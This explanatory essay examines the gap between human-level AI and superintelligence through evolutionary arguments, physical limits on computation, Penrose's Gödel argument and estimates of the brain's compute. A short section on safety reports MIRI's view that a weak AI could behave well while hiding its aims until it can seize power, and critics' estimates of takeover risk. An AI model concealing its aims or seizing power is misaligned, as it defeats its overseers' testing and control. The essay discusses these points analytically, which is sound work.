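# How Far Superhuman Intelligence Lies Beyond Human Intelligence: The Arguments from Evolution and Physics

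## What it means to say the gap is small

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than humans in virtually every domain. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965. Much of the present dispute about its dangers is over how much further engineers would have to go to build one once they had a system about as capable as a person. Some writers on AI risk argue that the gap may be small, mainly because the human brain evolved under limits on energy and head size that machines do not share, and because no known law of physics stops matter from computing more than a brain does.

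Both reasons mainly concern whether superhuman intelligence is possible. A reader can accept that it is possible but doubt that it lies close to human intelligence. The two claims are easy to confuse because the word "gap" doesn't specify which levels of intelligence are being compared or how the distance between them is measured.

### Which humans, and how far above them

Below, human-level AI means a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses nearly the same bar, the median human, for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in a collection of definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, refers to systems that outperform "humans at most economically valuable work"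 but doesn't specify which humans. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that almost everybody would fail a bar set at the level of the very best people, although people are the standard examples of general intelligence.

Superhuman means better than the best individual human, at one task or in general. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades and can do nothing else. The machine Good imagined would be superhuman in general, because it would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

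Superintelligence is a higher standard still. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field people care about (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because without a limit like this they could always win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Bostrom's scale extends further, to parity with the combined intellect of all humanity and well beyond.

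The choice of starting point and endpoint can decide whether the gap is small before anyone looks at evidence. If the starting point is a system that equals the best individual at everything, the gap to a superhuman system is almost nothing by definition. If the starting point is the median person and the endpoint is the DeepMind bar, the gap includes the distance from the median person to the best individual, plus the distance from the best individual to an entire research field. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects the climb from typical to exceptional human ability alone to take three to six years. That is the time he expects between "minimal" AGI, which does what most people can do, and "full" AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories.

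No human is an expert in everything, so a system that worked at expert level in every field, but never above it, would have a breadth that no person has. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between their two bars and accept that one could reasonably count it as a form of superintelligence.

### Design, computing and time

With the endpoints fixed, a gap can still be small by one measure and large by another. It can be measured by how much engineers must change the system's design, how much more computing or energy the better system needs, or how long it takes to build. People who worry about AI risk care most about time, but the arguments from evolution and physics are mainly about design and resources, so someone still has to estimate how long the design changes and added resources would take.

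Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computation a task needs counts as doubling the hardware. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude per year. They stress that every factor is uncertain and that the total could be much too high or too low.

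Their report also contains a case in which the three measures give different results. Suppose a company builds a human-level system and never improves it, but runs more copies of it and runs them faster. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such copies, each thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. Yet every copy would still be at human level, and the gap in design would be zero.

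The gap is enormous when measured in computing. If the bar is the work of 30,000 experts over ten years, that is 300,000 person-years. On the generous assumption that each copy of the AI works as well as one expert, a company that wanted to do that work in one year would need the equivalent of 300,000 copies running at human speed. That is roughly five to six orders of magnitude more computing than a single copy uses.

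The time needed then depends on how many copies the company can run at the start. If it starts with one and the number grows tenfold a year, it needs about five and a half years. If better algorithms count as design changes and are excluded, the number grows 3.75-fold a year and the company needs nine and a half years. A company that already has enough machines to run all the copies on the first day needs no time.

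The arithmetic assumes that labour adds up, and often it does not. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. A large crowd of typical people also may not be able to do what one exceptional person does. Genewein and colleagues treat how to organise such collectives as an open research question, separate from how many copies the hardware can hold.

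### The village idiot and Einstein

The picture behind much of this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) begins with the scale people use in daily life, a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then draws a second line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the last two almost touching, and that continues to the right beyond them.

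Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, perhaps with some minor genetic differences, so he considers the distance between them tiny "in the space of brain designs". His line therefore measures differences in design. He draws the human range as narrow and continues the line a long way past Einstein to claim that there is a lot of headroom, meaning that performance could rise far above the human level before some limit stops it.

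Many readers drew a forecast from the second claim. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) rejects the inference that, because brain architecture differs so little between the dumbest and the smartest human, AI should go from subhuman to superhuman extremely quickly. A small difference in design doesn't establish how quickly AI will get from one level to the other. Yudkowsky has since granted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of the village idiot to that of Einstein. This concession was about time and didn't change the claim about headroom.

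Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit. He told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, saying that someone raised on science fiction would reserve the right-hand side for minds the size of planets.

The distances depend on what the line measures. If it measures what a mind can achieve in physics, Einstein is far from the village idiot, and the idiot is close to the chimpanzee, since neither contributes anything. If it measures how much biological change separates two brains, Yudkowsky's spacing looks better, because the differences between apes and humans took millions of years to evolve and the differences among living humans did not. The anatomical argument also has a weakness. A mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum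 too, so a list of shared parts would also put the mouse next to Einstein, and the list alone cannot show that a difference in ability is small.

Critics have also attacked the spacing at the lower end, because human and ape abilities overlap. The most severely disabled people can do less than an average chimpanzee in some respects, and chimpanzees outdo ordinary adults at certain tasks. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes the overlap but replies that it stops mattering past some point. Humans irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. A growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at some point, even though nobody can name the day. This is a fair defence of the order of the points on the line, but it doesn't support any claim about the distances between them, which are what "small gap" refers to.

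*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* tries to measure the human range in units of computing. It matches the way AI test scores rise with effective compute to the way IQ scores vary among people, and concludes that the span from three standard deviations below the average to three above (about 90 IQ points) corresponds to nearly two orders of magnitude of training compute. That range is far wider than the range of human heights, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would cross it in about two years. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that IQ points and the logarithm of compute behave alike, so it should not carry much weight. Still, it shows how a range that spans a hundredfold difference in compute can be tiny in terms of design and take little time to cross.

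### Why no unit settles it

A distance on Yudkowsky's line would have a definite meaning if intelligence had a unit of measurement, as temperature does. Each existing candidate for that unit fails in a different way.

An IQ score measures how rare a performance is among humans, with fifteen points equal to one standard deviation, so the scale loses its meaning where there are no humans left to compare. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, but that lead can't be converted into a lead in chemistry. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* classes Elo ratings among the measures with units intrinsic to an activity, which are precise but less directly tied to what people care about.

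METR's time horizon, a more ambitious attempt, rates an AI model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that if equal additions to the horizon were equal additions to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two successive Anthropic models, would be larger than all progress from the dawn of time to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that. On a logarithmic scale the same step is unexceptional, but no theory shows that this scale is the right one. The essay leaves open whether such a theory will come, as thermodynamics eventually did for temperature, or whether people should talk less about a single "AI capability".

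Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there will be a single measure of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To get one number, somebody must sort all the goals and environments into types and give each type a weight. They argue that for any such scheme, another about as plausible would yield a very different score. They also expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman and subhuman abilities in the same system, and the record so far supports this. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that could program and speak dozens of languages, produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. By 2026 AI systems had proved, among other things, that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, a problem mathematicians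 had failed to solve for generations. Yet Genewein and colleagues still judged current models not general enough to count as AGI.

The question of the gap is still meaningful, but an answer must use a specific measure, such as operations per second, joules, years, or performance at a named task. A claim that superintelligence is "just above" human intelligence cannot be checked unless it specifies such a measure.

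### The two arguments, step by step

*The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025, is the fullest short statement of both arguments. The heading of its first section states that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. An older essay, *Plenty of room above us*, had already made the evolutionary point in one line, that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but the level at which slow neurons and the width of the birth canal happened to leave us.

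1. Natural selection shaped the human brain under constraints peculiar to animals, among them the size of head that can pass through the birth canal.
2. It did not select for science or mathematics, and it has had little time to try out designs for general intelligence, since humans are a young species.
3. Machines do not share these constraints. Developers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.
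4. Therefore human ability is not a ceiling, and machines can exceed it.

The argument from physics needs no history.

1. The brain is a physical system, and its intelligence comes from the computation it performs.
2. No known law of physics restricts matter to the amount or speed of computation found in a brain.
3. More computation, in the right organisation, gives more intelligence.
4. Therefore physical systems more intelligent than any human are possible.

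MIRI supports the second premise by pointing to existing hardware rather than physical law. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far larger memories, though for now they are much less energy-efficient. MIRI's minimum picture of a superintelligence, which relies on the same advantage, is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI also expects better thinking, but the minimum does not require it.

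The arguments from evolution and physics both conclude that superhuman intelligence is possible. To show that it is also near, the evolutionary argument needs a further premise, that evolutionary constraints were what limited intelligence, so relaxing them modestly would produce a large gain. The birth canal may well have stopped heads from growing, but that doesn't tell us how much cleverer a human with a larger head would have been. If ability rises slowly with brain size or computing power, intelligence far above ours could be possible, but each gain could require a large increase in one or the other.

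The physical argument lacks a different premise, that engineers who know how to build a human-level system will also know, or soon find out, how to turn additional computation into additional ability. Without it, the argument establishes at most where the physical limit lies, and whether that limit is "near" depends on how fast anyone can approach it. Physics permits a spacecraft that flies at a tenth of the speed of light, for example, but no one is about to launch one. The words "in the right organisation" in the third premise of the list hint at this requirement, and most of the difficulty is in finding that organisation.

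Besides evolution and physics, MIRI bases its case for speed on the history of automated tasks such as Go, where machines spent little time at the level of top professionals, and on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. It concludes that AI is much less likely to get stuck for a long period at about the level of the best human scientists and engineers, which is a more careful claim than "the gap is small". The claim takes the best people as its baseline, not typical ones, and it doesn't imply that AI will pass that level quickly. If nothing is special about the human level, progress should continue through it at its existing pace, which could be fast or slow.

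MIRI also rejects the idea of a human-level stage. It expects weak systems to show a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong systems to fall well outside the human range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree about weak systems. But if no system is ever simply human-level, "the time from human-level AI to superintelligence" has no clear starting point. For questions of safety, a better starting point is when systems can do most of the work that matters, such as AI research or breaking into computers, about as well as skilled people.

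### What a short step would mean for safety

The length of the step matters because engineers learn to make things safe largely by trial and error. MIRI describes current AI development as a process in which systems misbehave, developers correct them, and the next version is better. But it argues that many problems of alignment (robustly directing an AI system at the goals its developers intend) do not show up in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers would then have to solve them on "the first critical try", with a system whose failure could kill everyone. A short step makes this worse, because if only weeks separate a system that researchers can safely study from one that could overpower them, they have no time to learn from what little they can observe.

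Some AI safety researchers who share much of MIRI's worry object that this story moves too fast. If systems about as good as humans at programming, AI research and computer security existed for several years before wildly superhuman ones, researchers could test their safety methods on systems much closer to the dangerous kind and use those systems to work on the problem. Employees of AI companies, and probably everyone else, would also see what was happening. One of these critics judged that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. On that view, an argument that ignores the window omits one of the main facts about the situation, whatever one thinks should be done.

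MIRI's answer applies at any speed. Good behaviour from a system with no real chance to seize power may reveal little about how a system with such a chance would behave, since lying low until an opportunity comes is an obvious strategy. More years of testing do not remove this difference between the two situations. The critics accept that the difference exists but not that it must be fatal. Engineers regularly rely on tests made under conditions unlike the real ones. Whether they can do so here depends on what changes between the weaker systems and the stronger ones, above all on whether the weaker ones are already concealing their aims.

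The disagreement also affects policy. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, while a researcher who expects several years between human-level and superhuman systems has more reason to prepare to use that time. If the step takes weeks, that is not an option, because the evidence from human-level systems would arrive too late to act on.

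## What the laws of physics allow beyond the human brain

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) give a short version of the argument from physics in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. Three of its four authors were physicists (Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek), and the fourth, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist. Most of the article is about the risks of AI and how little research addresses them, but in one sentence they write that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" in ways that perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. They assume that the brain's intelligence comes from the computation its particles perform.

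The broader claim that introduces this point, that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", is false if taken literally. Physics limits how fast matter can compute and how much information it can hold, and sets a minimum for how much heat it must give off. The argument requires only that these limits lie well above what the brain achieves. Physicists have calculated several of them, but the assumption about computation needs checking first.

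### Whether thought is computable

The philosophers Heck and Rapaport (2013), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, both pointed out that a thing can be physical without being a computer. Heck suggested that the brain might perform quantum computations that let it do things no computer could do even in principle. The kind of quantum computers engineers now build could not do such things, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. Rapaport thought the better question was how much of human cognition is computable. Researchers had already shown that much of it is, at least in part, and he was hopeful about the rest.

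The best-known argument that some of it is not computable is the one the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem. If a formal system F is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, there is a true sentence about numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove. Yet a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can apparently see that G(F) is true, and so can do something F cannot. Since the same goes for every such F, Penrose concludes that no computer program captures what mathematicians do. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

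The mathematician can see only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and if F describes the workings of an entire human brain, there is no reason to expect anyone to know that. Cheng (2019) explains in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that no computable procedure can separate the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones, although a computable procedure can take any consistent system and produce a true sentence which that system cannot prove.

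Penrose answered that we could go through F's axioms and rules one at a time and recognise each as valid, because nobody bases their mathematics on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain would contain no such list. It would be a huge system that took in a statement and eventually put out "yes" or "no". Logicians can always construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but those rules might be about as complicated as the brain being simulated.

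Chalmers took another of Penrose's arguments more seriously, because it does not require anyone to inspect F. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows.

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures all of her mathematical reasoning.
2. She trusts her reasoning, so on this supposition F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound as well.
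3. It follows that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of the larger system, is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′). But she has just reached it using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F, and F′ contains both.
5. The supposition has led to a contradiction, and it would do so for any F.

Chalmers traced the contradiction to her trust in herself. Any reasoner that can do arithmetic, can think about its own beliefs and is certain of its own consistency will contradict itself. It can construct a sentence G that means "I do not believe G", and it can work out that believing G would make it inconsistent. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so it now believes G after all, which makes it inconsistent. The argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but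 cannot be unassailably certain of it, and that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption.

Penrose (1996), in a reply to nine critics, found it hard to accept that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods of proof. He limited his argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. Gödel's sentences are of this kind but Chalmers's sentence G is not, so Penrose held that this limit removes the paradox without undermining his argument. Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, though they agree less on what is wrong with them.

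There is also no independent evidence of the kind of physics Penrose needs. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that nobody knows of a process in nature that is absolutely non-computable. It adds that the usual equations for fluid flow, or for many bodies attracting one another, very probably have solutions that no computer could follow in general. But those equations are approximations, and a more accurate physics might be computable, for example if nature is discrete at the smallest scale.

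Even if Penrose is right, much of the 2014 argument still holds. He suggests that a physical process, involving quantum gravity in microtubules (tiny protein tubes inside cells), does the non-computable work. An engineer could then, in principle, build a device that used the same process, and no known law would stop the device from using it better than a brain does. Penrose's view would rule out duplicating human understanding on digital computers, but it would not rule out digital computers that outperform people. His argument is about everything an idealised mathematician could ever come to see, and AI systems have already solved problems that defeated real mathematicians for generations.

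### Heat, speed, memory and distance

Erasing information produces heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at absolute temperature T gives off at least

E = k T ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a paper from 2000, explains why there has to be such a cost. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer sets a memory cell to zero regardless of what it held before, the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it has become heat.

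The limit applies only to erasing information. John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that it applied to every logical step. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can recover the input, and the step need not give off any heat. An AND gate loses information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs produce that output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps. Physics therefore sets no minimum energy for a computation, provided the machine keeps its intermediate results or reversibly undoes them.

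Reversible computing has its own limits. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out that a machine can seem to beat Landauer's limit if it is supplied with blank memory. Preparing blank memory takes energy, so a fair comparison uses a machine that clears and reuses its own. For such a machine at room temperature, they give a benchmark of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

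Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

t = h / 4E

to move from one state to another that an observer could reliably tell apart, where h is Planck's constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this sort, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Lloyd notes that the design of the computer makes no difference to this total. If an engineer spreads the same energy over a thousand times as many logic gates, each gate runs a thousand times slower.

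Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit decades earlier, usually written as mc²/h bits per second for a computer of mass m, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the quantum uncertainty principle for energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin result avoids that mistake and, if all the computer's mass counts as usable energy, gives a limit four times as high.

The amount of information in a region of space is finite too. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

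I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. A finite amount of energy in a finite space can take only so many distinguishable forms, and the number of bits measures how many. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives roughly 10⁴² bits.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange information, though not the total amount of computation. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a typical modern processor completes several steps in that time. A signal needs about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth. The planet-sized minds that Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for could do a huge amount of work in parallel, but a train of thought that required a signal to cross the planet at every step could take only about 25 steps per second.

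### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits to calculate what the best possible one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. Its total energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting that into the Margolus–Levitin formula gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd estimated the computer's memory from the entropy that radiation of that energy would have if it filled a litre. This comes to about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's ceiling of 10⁴². Each bit could flip some 10¹⁹ times per second, or about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so the machine's parts would have to work almost independently. Compressing the computer shortens this delay without changing the number of operations per second. At the extreme it becomes a black hole, in which a signal gets around in about the time a bit takes to flip, but the memory falls to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

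This laptop is unlikely ever to be built. To use all of its energy for computing, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, which produces heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the computer would need a power supply of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd warns that even ingenious engineers may never reach such limits.

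His more modest version leaves the matter intact. If a large share of the atomic nuclei in a kilogram of matter each stored one bit, and the machine computed through electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons, it could perform around 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude fewer than the exploding laptop could perform but, on any reasonable estimate, still vastly more than a brain can.

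### What a brain does with 20 watts

To say how much more computation physics allows, we need an estimate of how much the brain does. The most thorough is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and expressed the estimate in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

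Carlsmith's central estimate starts from the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. There are about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows 1 FLOP per signal at the low end and 100 at the high end, to cover learning and other complications, and gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimating by neuron gives the same range, if computing when one of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons should fire takes between a hundred and a million FLOP/s.

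Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Both figures assume the right software, and neither measures how many operations the brain itself performs. More efficient software might need less computing power.

The range could also be too low. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Scaling up neural networks that predict the activity of retinal cells to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate less weight, partly because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires, and says readers should treat all the figures as tentative.

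Now compare this with Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, at a body temperature of 310 kelvin. Erasing one bit at that temperature costs at least

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Dividing 20 by this number gives about 7 × 10²¹. That is how many bits the brain could erase per second if it spent all its energy erasing them with perfect efficiency.

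The physical limit of 7 × 10²¹ is in bit erasures and the brain estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ are in FLOPs, so comparing them does not show that the brain falls five to nine orders of magnitude short of the limit. An erasure is a loss of information, a FLOP is a piece of arithmetic, and the number of one does not determine the number of the other. Factoring the product of two prime numbers, for example, loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the product back. In principle a machine could do it without erasing any bits, but for large numbers it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

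To convert one unit into the other, we have to assume a particular way of doing arithmetic. An ordinary operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Real circuits lose many more in the intermediate steps. The table shows how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on 20 watts at body temperature, using figures that Carlsmith collected for 8-bit arithmetic.

| What one operation erases | Bits erased | FLOP/s on 20 watts | Orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's range for the brain |
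|---|---|---|---|
| Only the input that the output doesn't preserve | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4 to 8 |
| As much as the most efficient current design for a digital multiplier | 512 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2 to 6 |
| One bit for each transistor in a digital multiplier | about 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 to 5 |

All three ceilings are above the whole range for the brain, but the margin varies from a factor of about 20 to nearly 100 million, depending on the assumptions. A machine that computed reversibly could exceed all three ceilings.

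The table describes machines rather than brains, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the difficulty to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which helps if the old bridge is brick but is of very little use if it is steel. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computing, considered researchers "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works". The calculation also leaves open whether brain tissue is already close to the best that living cells can do with 20 watts.

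### How far current technology is from the limits

The same problem of units can make the gap between today's computers and the physical limit look almost any size. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token, a chunk of text slightly shorter than a word. They assign 12 bits of information to a token and calculate that erasing them takes at least 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. By this measure, current AI is nearly 20 orders of magnitude less efficient than physics allows.

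That figure compares the energy used by the entire computation with the minimum energy needed to erase its short output. As Litowitz and colleagues acknowledge, producing one token takes around 10¹² FLOP. If we allow ten erasures for each of those operations, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules and the gap shrinks to about eight orders of magnitude. Better versions of the present machines could not deliver the other twelve, which would require either reversible hardware or a program that needed almost no arithmetic to write a word.

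Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate the remaining room for improvement more carefully in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They measure this room in effective compute, with separate estimates for software and chips.

For chips, they start from Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and assume ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips at the time achieved about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower, though they report the gap as about 6. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the present kind of chip can gain only about 2 of those orders of magnitude, so the rest depends on technology that nobody has built.

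The assumption of ten erasures is generous. With the 512 erasures that Carlsmith cites for a good multiplier, the room for improvement falls below 5 orders of magnitude. But as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, reversible computing could raise the limit above 6 orders of magnitude, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

The software estimate is larger and much less certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, based on about thirty years at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They compare this with a projected 10²⁹ FLOP for training GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be a hundred thousand times more efficient at learning, and software would have room to improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

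They then argue that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, evolution searched blindly for the brain's design, and brains have to satisfy biological constraints. Davidson's estimate, which was still forthcoming, put these factors at another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and the headline figure of 13 is the midpoint.

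More than half of the 13 orders of magnitude therefore comes from judgments about how much better than a brain a learner could be. No one has measured this or derived it from physics, as Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Using a midpoint also makes the estimate look more certain than it is, since the ends of the range differ by a factor of a hundred million. The first 5 orders of magnitude rely on a figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves out evolution's search, over hundreds of millions of years, for the structure a newborn's brain starts with. This omission is reasonable if the question is how efficient a learning algorithm can be once someone has it, but it hides how hard one is to find.

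Together, software and chips give about 19 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues add 5 more for building more chips and powering them with solar energy collected on Earth, and another 9 if the builders could capture all of the Sun's output, for a total of 33. They call the work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also set aside regulation and other human constraints, and warn that progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits, for instance because each improvement becomes harder to find than the last.

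### What the argument proves

The conclusion that Hawking and colleagues drew is very well supported. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even if each FLOP took a million of these operations, the kilogram could perform 10³⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought a computer was unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match a brain, which is 13 orders of magnitude less. The estimates of the brain's computing power could be badly wrong and physics would still permit a machine that computes far more than we do.

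Being allowed by the laws of physics is a weak condition, though. A one-kilogram stone contains as much energy as Lloyd's laptop, so the Margolus–Levitin formula gives it the same ceiling of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but the stone does no useful computing. A computer differs from the stone in how its matter is organised, and none of the formulas describes how to find such an organisation.

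By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the estimated range for the human brain. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above that range. Nobody had human-level AI that year, because developers lacked the right software and the much larger amount of computation needed to train it. In some cases the machines also lacked enough memory or could not move data quickly enough. The laws of physics did not set the pace of AI in 2020, so nobody could have used the distance to the physical limits to predict how many years of work remained.

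The physical limits also do not show that more computation would make a system more intelligent. Whether more computation would produce better thoughts, and not just faster ones, depends on the algorithm and the task. Some problems get harder so quickly with size that even a trillion times more computation would barely help.

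## Whether the brain is already close to the best its energy and materials permit

Physics allows matter in general to compute far more than a brain does, but a brain is made of living cells and runs on about 20 watts. Evolution may already have brought it close to the best that those cells and that much energy permit. If so, small changes would not improve the brain much, and a machine that surpassed it would need much more energy or quite different parts.

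In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the journalist Douglas Fox reviewed the ways a brain made of neurons could become more powerful. Each has drawbacks that grow quickly.

### Larger brains and faster fibres

The most obvious change is to add neurons. A neuron sends signals down its axon, a long fibre that branches at the end and connects to other cells at synapses. Among most mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, which can connect to more cells. But big neurons pack less densely, so the axons between them must be longer and signals take longer to arrive. A signal takes over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

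Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 percent. An axon that is twice as fast has to be four times as wide, so it uses four times the energy and, because volume grows with the square of the width, takes up sixteen times the space.

Wiring takes up space that could otherwise hold the cells that do the computing. Across species, the volume of white matter (the long axons) grows faster with brain size than that of grey matter (mainly the cell bodies and their local connections). Fox gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep the halves of a bigger brain as well connected as in a smaller one, with no extra delay, it would push them so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

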